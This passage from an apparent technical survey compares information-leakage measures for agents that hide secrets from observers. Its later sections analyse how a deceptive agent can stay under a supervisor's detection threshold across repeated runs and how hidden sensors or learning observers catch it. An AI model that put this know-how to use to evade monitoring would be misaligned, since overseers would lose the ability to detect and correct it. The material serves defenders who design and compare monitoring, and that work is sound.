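For an attacker with eight tries, the 61-bit program leaks 61 bits and the all-or-nothing program leaks 58. Now suppose the attacker can either guess once, setting off an alarm if wrong, or walk away. Let a correct guess be worth 1, walking away 0.5 and a wrong guess 0. Against the 61-bit program, the attacker should always walk away, since its best guess is right only one time in eight. Its expected gain stays at 0.5, so the leak is zero. Against the all-or-nothing program, the attacker guesses when it knows X and walks away otherwise, which raises its expected gain from 0.5 to 0.5625. This is a leak of 0.17 bits, so the all-or-nothing program now leaks more than the 61-bit program.

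Zhang and Mustafa scored smart-meter attackers on how well they identified appliances and their power use. Modeling a burglar who only wants to know whether anyone is home would require a different gain function.

A poor choice of gain function can hide a serious leak. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) discusses a system that publishes either a string of random bits or the same string with every bit flipped, depending on a hidden coin toss. Any guess at the string gets half of the bits wrong on average, which is no better than guessing blindly. But given the output, only two strings are possible, so an attacker who can check guesses needs at most two.

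### Two policies that hide one bit

The same disagreements arise for agents. Suppose a delivery robot wants to hide whether it is carrying medicine, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Under policy P, its behavior reveals the answer in 1% of runs and reveals nothing in the other runs. Under policy Q, its behavior suggests an answer in every run, but that answer is wrong 44% of the time.

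The mutual information is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 bits for P and 1 − h(0.44) = 0.01 bits for Q, where h is again the entropy of a biased coin. Without watching, an observer guesses correctly half the time. Watching raises the success rate to 50.5% under P and 56% under Q, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂ 1.01 = 0.014 bits for P and log₂ 1.12 = 0.164 bits for Q.

Differential privacy gives the opposite ranking if the two values of the secret count as adjacent inputs. Under P, a run that reveals medicine has probability zero when there is no medicine, so no finite ε satisfies the definition. Under Q, either suggestion is at most 0.56/0.44 = 1.27 times as likely under one value as under the other, so ε = ln 1.27 = 0.24.

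| Measure | Policy P | Policy Q | Which leaks more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.010 | 0.010 | About equal |
| Min-entropy leakage (bits) | 0.014 | 0.164 | Q |
| ε, with δ = 0 | Infinite | 0.24 | P |
| δ, with ε = 0 | 0.01 | 0.12 | Q |
| KL divergence between what the observer sees with and without medicine (nats) | Infinite | 0.029 | P |
| Runs that prove the answer | 1% | None | P |

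Even within differential privacy, the verdict on P depends on δ. P has no finite ε when δ is zero, because rare runs reveal the secret, but a δ of 0.01 is enough to cover those runs.

Which policy is better depends on what an observer would do with the information. Suppose thieves watch 1,000 such robots. If they must guess whether each one has medicine, they are right about 505 times under P and 560 times under Q. If they attack only when certain that a robot has medicine, they can attack about five robots under P and none under Q. Q is therefore better against cautious thieves, and P against thieves who will act on a slight hint.

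### An observer whose aim is unknown

Min-entropy leakage also depends on how likely each value of the secret is beforehand. Suppose a signal indicates whether a resident is home, with the same 44% error rate as policy Q, and the resident is away 70% of the time. An observer should guess "away" whatever the signal, so the signal leaks zero bits by this measure. A signal like policy P's would leak 0.006 bits, so P would now leak more than Q.

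An observer may instead want to know whether the resident is at home, at the office, at the gym or elsewhere. Suppose the resident spends 30%, 30%, 30% and 10% of the time in these places, respectively. Without the signal, the observer can guess correctly 30% of the time. With it, the observer guesses "home" or "office" according to the signal and is right 33.6% of the time, an improvement by a factor of 1.12.

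Maximal leakage, as Issa and colleagues define it, is the logarithm of the largest such factor for any discrete quantity related to the output only through the secret. There are infinitely many of these quantities, but Issa and colleagues prove a simple formula:

maximal leakage = log₂ Σ max P(y | x) bits,

where the sum runs over outputs y and the maximum over possible secrets x. For policy Q, the sum is 0.56 + 0.56 = 1.12. For policy P, it is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.99 = 1.01. The results match the min-entropy leakage for equally likely secrets, but they stay the same for any other probabilities, as long as no secret is impossible.

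If the maximal leakage is ℓ bits, watching multiplies an observer's chance of correctly guessing anything about the secret by at most 2^ℓ. The bound still holds if the observer has several guesses, needs only an approximate answer, is scored by some other gain function, or decides what to guess after seeing the output.

Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and can be far larger. It is 16 times as large for policy Q, and would be about 1,000 times as large if Q's suggestions were wrong 49.9% of the time. A designer therefore cannot bound maximal leakage by a fixed multiple of mutual information.

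However, maximal leakage still averages over outputs. Issa and colleagues assume that the designer can tolerate a rare output that gives away the secret. This assumption may suit the owner of 1,000 robots better than someone with a single secret to keep. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) therefore includes a single-output version of its measure, which is based on the number of guesses. Policy P's most revealing output doubles the chance of a correct guess, a leak of 1 bit, while Q's most revealing output leaks 0.164 bits.

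Maximal leakage is also hard to estimate without a model. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, and is larger when some secrets are rare. One grid in Shi and colleagues' experiments has up to 13 billion possible sequences of readings, so estimating its leakage from runs alone would be impractical.

### Secrets that depend on the policy

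Mutual information, min-entropy leakage and g-leakage all compare what the observer knows before and after watching. This comparison can mislead if the agent's policy also changes the secret, as it does when the secret is the run's final state.

In the three-state system with the red and blue sensors, an agent that never leaves q0 leaks nothing about whether it ends in q1. But an informed observer, like the one Shi and colleagues use, knows from the start that the agent will not end in q1, so the observer's guess is always correct.

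The same effect appears in less extreme cases. An agent that waits one step and then always leaves q0 has a mutual information of 0.50 bits and a min-entropy leakage of 0.58 bits. If it instead leaves on the second step with probability 0.78, both fall to about 0.4 bits, but the observer guesses correctly 81% of the time rather than 75%. A designer who wants to keep the observer from knowing the answer should measure the observer's remaining uncertainty or error rate, not the reduction.

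### Leakage that accumulates

An agent usually produces many readings, so small leaks add up. Suppose the robot carries the same cargo for 100 independent runs. Under policy P, at least one run reveals the cargo with 63% probability, so the observer guesses correctly 82% of the time. Under policy Q, an observer who follows the majority of the suggestions is right about 88% of the time. The mutual information is about 0.6 bits under both policies.

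Adding up the single-run figures can greatly overstate the total leakage. For Q, 100 runs at 0.164 bits each would add up to 16.4 bits, but the secret contains only one bit. The value of ε does reach its sum of 24, because all 100 suggestions might agree. A record in which they all agree is about 30 billion times as likely under one value of the secret as under the other, but it occurs in fewer than one in 10²⁵ histories.

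If the cargo is instead chosen afresh before every run, mutual information and maximal leakage both add exactly across runs. Under Q, the maximal leakage over 100 runs is 16.4 bits. This raises the chance of guessing all 100 cargoes correctly from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to about 2⁻⁸⁴, which is still negligible.

Independent noise on each bit is not always the best protection under this measure. A robot could reveal 12 of the 100 cargoes exactly and choose its suggestions about the other 88 at random. Its suggestions would still be right 56% of the time on average, but the maximal leakage would be only 12 bits. Similarly, Issa and colleagues prove that encryption schemes that treat each symbol separately are generally not optimal.

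Min-entropy leakage can stay at zero for several signals and then become positive. Suppose the resident who is away 70% of the time stays in one place while the observer collects independent signals. With up to three signals, the observer's best guess is always "away", so the leakage is zero. With four, the best guess is "home" if all four indicate it, and the leakage is 0.007 bits. A designer who checked each signal separately would miss this leak.

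Maximal leakage avoids this problem. When readings are independent given the secret, the total leakage is at most the sum of the separate leaks, so two signals like Q's can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most 1.12 × 1.12 = 1.25. An agent's readings are seldom independent, since each state depends on the one before. *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks* (Makur and Singh, 2025) bounds the leakage in networks of dependent variables. Its method adds variables one at a time, multiplies the factors, and subtracts a correction when the earlier variables can look the same under every secret. Earlier bounds of this kind covered only two-valued secrets. The new ones require a technical condition, which noise like that of P and Q satisfies.

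### Observers who choose what to ask

An observer can learn more by choosing each observation based on the earlier ones. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks* (Köpf and Basin, 2007) studies attackers who send messages to a device and infer its secret key from side effects of the computation, such as how long it takes.

In one example, the key is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the attacker can ask whether it is 1, whether it is at most 2, or whether it is 4. An adaptive attacker first asks whether the key is at most 2. If so, it asks whether the key is 1, and otherwise whether it is 4, which always identifies the key. An attacker who fixes two questions in advance cannot tell two of the keys apart. If all four keys are equally likely, this attacker learns 1.5 bits instead of 2 and guesses correctly 75% of the time.

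Köpf and Basin measure a system's resistance by the uncertainty that remains after n steps of the best possible attack. This gives a curve rather than a single number, so a designer can see how many interactions are safe.

The advantage of adapting can be much larger. Boreale and Pampaloni's *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes a secret hidden in one of N envelopes, with a note in each of the others giving the secret's location. An adaptive attacker needs to open at most two envelopes, while one who follows a fixed list may have to open N − 1.

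But adapting only reduces the number of queries an attacker needs. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that a fixed plan can learn at least as much as an adaptive one if it repeats each possible query as many times as the adaptive plan has steps. If the answers are deterministic, asking each query once is enough. In another of their examples, an attacker tries to find a patient among ten hospital records by asking for the patient's ZIP code, age and discharge date. One adaptive plan with two questions yields 2.45 bits. Asking all three questions in a fixed order yields 2.92 bits. No plan can yield more, because two pairs of records give identical answers to all three questions. The designer of such a database can therefore test fixed plans, which are easier to analyze.

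This result assumes that a test does not change the system, which is rarely true of an agent in an MDP. A guard can block a corridor to see which way a robot turns, but the robot has then moved, so the guard cannot try another test from the original position. The order of the tests therefore matters, and some combinations are impossible.

The attacker can find the best adaptive plan by solving an MDP whose states are the attacker's beliefs about the secret. The plan's value is the leak from the first question plus the average leak from the best continuation after each answer. This holds for any measure of uncertainty that is continuous and concave, including Shannon entropy, the error rate of the best guess, and the expected number of guesses. Min-entropy is not concave, but Boreale and Pampaloni can express it through the error rate. The computation needed to find this plan grows exponentially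 with the number of questions. If a compact formula describes the system, the number of possible questions may be huge, and even deciding whether a single question can reveal anything is NP-hard.

If the observer's actions influence the secret, as when a cloud service controls a client's heater, the designer also has to choose between mutual information and directed information.

### The most that a program can leak

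A designer who does not know how likely each secret is can compute the channel capacity, which is the largest mutual information that any probabilities for the secrets can give. For a deterministic program, the mutual information equals the entropy of the output, so the capacity is the highest entropy the output can have.

The all-or-nothing program has a capacity of 61 bits, which it reaches when all of its outputs are equally likely, so that X is almost always a multiple of 8. The nine-bit program has a capacity of 9 bits. Mutual information therefore ranks the two programs correctly if the designer assumes the worst-case distribution for the secret. For a deterministic program, capacity equals maximal leakage, because both are the logarithm of the number of possible outputs.

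Larger programs can have too many outputs to count directly. Savas and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that the most an adversary can learn from a deterministic program modeled as an MDP is the MDP's maximum entropy. In this model, the choices represent how the program's behavior depends on the secret. The convex optimization used to make a robot's route unpredictable can therefore also calculate a program's maximum leakage.

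For example, suppose a program reports whether a file exists and, if it does, which of three types it is. This has the same structure as the robot with four paths, so the program can leak at most 2 bits. It leaks the full 2 bits when the file exists with probability 3/4 and the three types are equally likely.

High entropy is good for the robot but bad for the program because it has a different cause in each case. The robot's route varies because the robot makes random choices, which need not depend on a secret, whereas a deterministic program's output varies only because the secret does.

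### Choosing a measure

In the table, a record is everything the observer sees in one run.

| Measure | Question it answers | Observer it assumes | Average or worst case | How it adds up over time | How hard it is to optimize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | How closely does the agent's behavior match the reference policy? | Knows the reference policy and may use any test | Average evidence | Adds up over steps and independent runs | Convex if the observer sees every state; NP-hard under partial observation |
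| Detection probability | How often does a particular test flag the agent? | Informed, with a fixed threshold | Average over runs | No simple rule | Local search |
| Path entropy | How hard is the route to predict? | Informed, and sees every state | Average | Adds up over steps | Convex |
| Conditional entropy and mutual information | How uncertain is the observer afterward, and how much has it learned? | Informed | Average | Each reading counts for what it adds to earlier ones | Usually local search; a belief MDP in some cases |
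| Min-entropy leakage | How much does watching help the observer guess the secret in one try? | Informed | Average | Readings that leak nothing separately can leak together | Convex for a single output; the number of records grows exponentially with time |
| g-leakage | How much does watching help an attacker with a particular aim? | Informed, with a known gain function | Average | Readings that leak nothing separately can leak together | Convex for a single output; the number of records grows exponentially with time |
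| Maximal leakage | How much could watching help an attacker guess anything about the secret? | Informed, with unknown aims | Average over outputs, worst case over aims | At most the sum, if readings are independent given the secret | Convex for a single output; the number of records grows exponentially with time |
| Differential privacy | How much can one protected input change the probability of any output? | Anyone, with any background knowledge | Worst case, with rare exceptions if δ is positive | At most the sum of the ε's and δ's | A formula sets the noise, but the loss of reward can be large |
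| Opacity | Can the observer ever be certain of the secret? | Knows which runs are possible, but not their probabilities | Worst case | Must hold after every possible observation | PSPACE-complete even to check |

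## Assumptions behind the guarantees and how they fail

Every guarantee in the previous sections depends on a model of the agent, its environment and its observer. The agent is safer than the guarantee implies if the modeled observer knows things that a real one would not, but it may be much less safe if a real observer has evidence that the model leaves out.

### Knowing the agent's policy

Ma and colleagues describe their informed observer as a conservative assumption, because a real observer doesn't have the agent's policy and may be worse at detecting the agent. The size of this gap depends on how much data the observer has. In the four-state example, the agent raises its chance of reaching s3 from 10% to 20%. After 100 runs, an informed observer who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate catches the agent 89% of the time. An observer who knows only the reference policy can use a standard chi-squared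 test to compare how often the agent ends in each state with how often it would under that policy, which catches the agent about 78% of the time. Keeping its policy secret therefore gives the agent only modest protection here.

An informed observer has no extra sensors, no outside knowledge of the secret and no records of earlier runs unless the designer adds them to the model.

### Repeated runs

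Many guarantees cover a single run, but a supervisor can usually keep records from earlier runs. For the 0.044-nat policy from the four-state example, the table compares the error rates of the best test with the Bretagnolle–Huber bound that Patil and colleagues use, which is ½ exp(−n·KL) after n runs.

| Runs | Guaranteed minimum for the sum of error rates | Actual sum for the best test |
|---|---|---|
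| 1 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.15 |
| 300 | Less than 0.000001 | 0.01 |

After 100 runs the guarantee is almost useless, although the supervisor still makes mistakes even with the best test. That test flags any agent that reaches s3 at least 15 times in the 100 runs. It wrongly flags an honest agent 7% of the time and misses the deceptive one 8% of the time.

Stein's lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, limits how fast a supervisor's false-alarm rate can shrink while its miss rate stays fixed. The fastest possible exponential rate is KL(Q‖R) per run, and a likelihood-ratio test achieves it. If the agent is deceptive, the average log-likelihood ratio per run settles near KL(Q‖R) over many runs, so the supervisor can set its threshold slightly below this value and still catch nearly every deceptive agent. An honest agent produces a record with a likelihood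 ratio above k at most 1/k of the time, so over n runs it exceeds the threshold with probability roughly exp(−n·KL(Q‖R)).

If the supervisor fixes the false-alarm rate instead, the lowest possible miss rate shrinks roughly as exp(−n·KL(R‖Q)). The agent in the deception problem minimizes KL(Q‖R), so it does not directly control how fast the miss rate falls. For the 0.044-nat policy, KL(R‖Q) is 0.037, so the difference is small. A supervisor with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 140 runs to catch this agent 95% of the time. The sum of the two error rates falls more slowly, roughly as exp(−0.010n), because the supervisor has to reduce both at once.

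An agent that expects 100 runs has to spread the same total divergence, 0.044 nats, over all of them. It can then reach s3 in only 10.9% of runs, instead of the 20% possible in a single run. That is about 0.9 extra successes in 100 runs, compared with 0.1 in a single run. For small deviations, divergence grows with the square of the deviation, so the number of extra successes grows only with the square root of the number of runs.

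### A single run that never ends

A single long run does not always expose the agent. Duan, Savas and colleagues (2021), in *On the Detection of Markov Decision Processes*, study when an observer can distinguish two MDPs with an error rate that approaches zero. The MDPs have the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. The observer knows both models, chooses the actions, and sees every state.

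Duan and colleagues call a state and action informative if the two MDPs give different but overlapping distributions for the next state. They prove that the error rate approaches zero exactly when, with probability one, the run visits informative pairs infinitely often or includes a transition that only one of the MDPs allows. If a stationary policy achieves this, the error falls exponentially. The error still approaches zero if the observer starts with the wrong prior, as long as that prior gives both MDPs a nonzero probability.

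The proof follows the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

B = Σ √(P₁(h) P₂(h)),

where the sum runs over all possible histories h, and P₁ and P₂ are their probabilities under the two models. The coefficient starts at 1 and can fall only when the run visits a pair that distinguishes the models. If the models are equally likely beforehand, the error rate of the best test is between B²/4 and B/2.

In one example, a person on an 8×8 grid is either a normal visitor or an intruder, and both tend to drift toward a park. They behave alike except when the observer uses active surveillance inside the park, so an observer who only watches passively learns nothing about which type the person is, however long it watches. Under active surveillance in the park, the intruder moves in each direction that leads out with probability 0.35, compared with 0.15 for a normal visitor. If two directions lead out and two do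 not, each step under surveillance multiplies B by 0.917, and 45 such steps bring the error rate below 1%.

The same reasoning applies when the two candidates are policies in a single MDP. The agent that Karabag and colleagues study returns to the reference policy once it reaches its target, so the evidence from that run stops growing, even if the supervisor watches forever. If an agent deviates every day, the evidence can keep growing.

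### The wrong noise level

Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when the designer is wrong about the noise level, which is the probability of slipping to each side. They built covert policies for three noise levels, all with the 20% limit on detection, and ran each policy at all three levels.

| Noise level the designer assumed | Detected at an actual level of 0.05 | Detected at 0.10 | Detected at 0.15 |
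|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16.8% | 7.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.10 | 28.9% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| 0.15 | 33.2% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

The limit failed only when the environment was less noisy than the designer had assumed. It held when the environment was noisier, presumably because frequent slips make unusual readings look normal. Ma and colleagues suspect that this pattern holds more widely, but they tested only one grid. A designer who is unsure of the noise level could plan for the lowest plausible level, though this might reduce the reward.

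Minimizing KL divergence does not avoid the problem. Suppose the reference action β in the four-state example actually leads to s3 with probability 0.02, not 0.1. An agent that takes γ 11% of the time calculates its divergence as 0.044 nats, but the true value is 0.138. If β never leads to s3, the true divergence is infinite.

### Observers who learn

Deception that fools an observer once may not work again. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent cross simulated grids 400 times while a neural network predicted which of five goals the agent was heading for. The network had first trained on direct routes. In each run, it made its prediction after receiving the first 40% to 60% of the route, then trained on the full route and the true goal.

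One existing deceptive method did well at first because the network had been trained only on agents that weren't hiding their goals. But the method's routes were similar, so the network learned which opening moves went with which goal. By the last run, it could identify the goal early in the journey. A simple adaptive agent changed its policy after each run, but its goal also became easier to predict because it was always responding to an earlier version of the network.

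Cao and colleagues' method also changes the policy after each run, and after every two runs it revises the starting point for these changes. Throughout the 400 runs, the network assigned the true goal a lower probability under this method than under any of the others, though the routes were slightly longer. In another test, simulated pirates chased the agent toward the goal to which the network assigned the highest probability. As the network learned, the pirates caught agents more often under every method, but the increase was slowest under the new one.

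Cao and colleagues argue that their method anticipates how the observer will learn, and they derive a second-derivative term to represent this. However, their experiments drop second-derivative terms to save computation, so anticipation may not explain the results. Both sides also get unusual help in the test, since the observer learns the true goal after every run and the agent learns what the observer guessed. It is unclear from the description whether the goal changes between runs. If it does not, the observer could soon predict it without looking at the route.

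A guarantee against an informed observer already assumes that the observer knows the policy, so it still holds if an observer learns the policy over time. It may fail if the secret stays the same over many runs and the observer collects evidence about it from each one.

### Observers who intervene

Most methods assume that the observer only watches. In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, the observer can also place an obstacle in the agent's way. The observer chooses the obstacle i that maximizes the agent's expected cost, Σ_G b(G) J(G, i), where b(G) is the probability that the observer assigns to goal G and J(G, i) is the agent's cost of reaching G when obstacle i is in place.

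Keeping this observer uncertain may not stop it from choosing the action that hinders the agent most. Suppose the observer can block one of two doors. Blocking the north door adds 8 steps to a trip to goal A and none to a trip to goal B, while blocking the south door adds 4 steps to a trip to B and none to a trip to A. The agent is going to A. If the observer considers the goals equally likely, it expects to add 4 steps by blocking the north door and 2 by blocking the south door. It therefore correctly blocks the north door, even though it is maximally uncertain about the goal. To make the observer block the south door, the agent has to lower the probability the observer assigns to A to less than one third.

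In the paper, the agent can have either of two aims. One is to minimize the cost the observer expects to impose, which in this example means holding the belief in A at one third. The other is to minimize the actual cost of the obstacle the observer will choose, for which any belief in A below one third works. Linear programming can find a policy for either aim.

In tests on two grids, agents using methods designed for passive observers often took the shortest path or made detours toward goals that the observer could not affect. The new method helped mainly when the observer intervened between steps 1 and 5 on the first grid and between steps 19 and 30 on the second. In these periods, it matched or beat a cautious planner that prepares for the worst obstacle, but on the second grid an older method that tries to keep the goals equally likely did better after step 26. Outside these periods,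 results were mixed, and the older methods did better on the first grid. The agent also needs to know which obstacles are available and how the observer forms its beliefs.

In their study of inattention, Karabag and colleagues prove that a player who chooses its own sensors loses at most α/(1 − γ) compared with one who sees everything, provided the player's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Here α is a limit on the player's uncertainty at each step, weighted by how much its choices matter, and γ is the discount factor. The bound can fail when the beliefs are wrong. In their counterexample, the player is certain that it starts in one state when it is in another, and its only sensor always gives the same reading. Its measured uncertainty is zero, yet its loss is 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible, which is 20 for γ = 0.95.

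### Outside knowledge and unknown sensors

An observer may have information about the secret from sources other than watching the agent. Suppose the agent in the three-state system waits one step and then leaves, and the observer also receives an independent tip about the final state that is right 80% of the time. The tip lets the observer guess correctly in most cases where all three readings are blank, which lowers its error rate from 25% to 10% and its remaining uncertainty from 0.5 to 0.36 bits. A designer who expects such a tip can include it in the observation function.

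The leak is much worse if the observer learns about the agent's random choices. Suppose a courier tosses a fair coin before each trip to hide which of two clients it is visiting. On heads, it takes the north road to client A or the south road to client B, and on tails it swaps the roads. The road alone reveals nothing about the client, so the mutual information between them is zero. But an observer who can predict the coin can work out the client from the road every time. A phone that sends fictitious queries has a similar weakness, because the server may be able to recognize them by their timing.

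Differential privacy works well even when the observer has outside knowledge about the protected input. It cannot remove that knowledge, but it limits how far an output can shift the odds, whatever the observer already believed. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, seeing the output can raise a belief in one of two adjacent inputs from 50% to at most 73%, or from 90% to at most 96%.

The guarantees can also fail if the supervisor has sensors that the agent doesn't know about. Suppose the supervisor in the four-state example appears to have only one sensor, which can't distinguish s3 from the state that β reaches 80% of the time. With that sensor alone, an agent that always takes γ has a divergence of 0.105 nats, and the error rates of the best test sum to 0.9. If the supervisor also has a hidden camera at s3, the divergence is 2.30 nats and the sum falls to 0.1. The agent can avoid this risk by keeping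 the divergence of the full path low.

### Rare revealing runs and local optima

A policy can have a low average divergence and still expose the agent in a few runs. Suppose an agent does something in 1% of its runs that would happen in only one run in 10,000 under the reference policy. Its divergence is 0.036 nats, which is lower than that of the 0.044-nat policy. But when this event happens, the record is 100 times as likely under the agent's policy as under the reference policy. With the 0.044-nat policy, this ratio never exceeds 2. A designer can rule out such runs by capping the ratio for every path, but the agent's success rate then cannot exceed the cap times the success rate of the reference policy.

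A solver that finds only local optima may miss a better policy. An intruder who uses such a solver loses only reward, but a security team that uses it to find out what an intruder could do may underestimate the threat.

The local search that Karabag and colleagues use to choose a reference policy may miss the best one. But a supervisor who knows the agent's target can calculate the best deceptive response to any candidate policy exactly, and so can tell how good the chosen policy is under the model.

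### Comparing defenses instead of certifying them

Even if the absolute numbers are unreliable, the methods can still help a defender choose between sensors or reference policies. Ma and colleagues suggest treating a covert policy as a counterexample. The defender computes a policy that evades its sensors, changes the sensors to detect it, and starts again. Some errors leave the ranking of the options unchanged. Repetition, for example, multiplies the divergence for every reference policy by the same number.

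Other errors can change the ranking when two options are close. In the example with three final states, the supervisor does better with α as its reference policy (1.30 nats) than with β (1.22). If γ, the agent's action, leads to q1 and q2 equally often, the figures become 1.14 for α and 1.20 for β, so β is better. A defender should therefore trust a large difference more than a small one, and check whether the ranking holds under other plausible models. Comparisons of sensor layouts that rely on local search need extra care, because the solver may have come closer to the intruder's best policy for one layout than for the other.

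Most of the evidence still comes from simulations. Ma and colleagues use one 10×10 grid, and Cao and colleagues use grids up to 100×100. *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)* (Shymanski, Nivison and Sen, 2026) also tests its deceptive agents on a grid and in a simulated chase. Exceptions include the boat and drone that faced occasional checks, the San Francisco road network with real traffic data, and the battery controllers tested on data from British homes. In the traffic and battery studies, however, the observers were statistical tests or computer programs, not people who could change their methods or look for other evidence.
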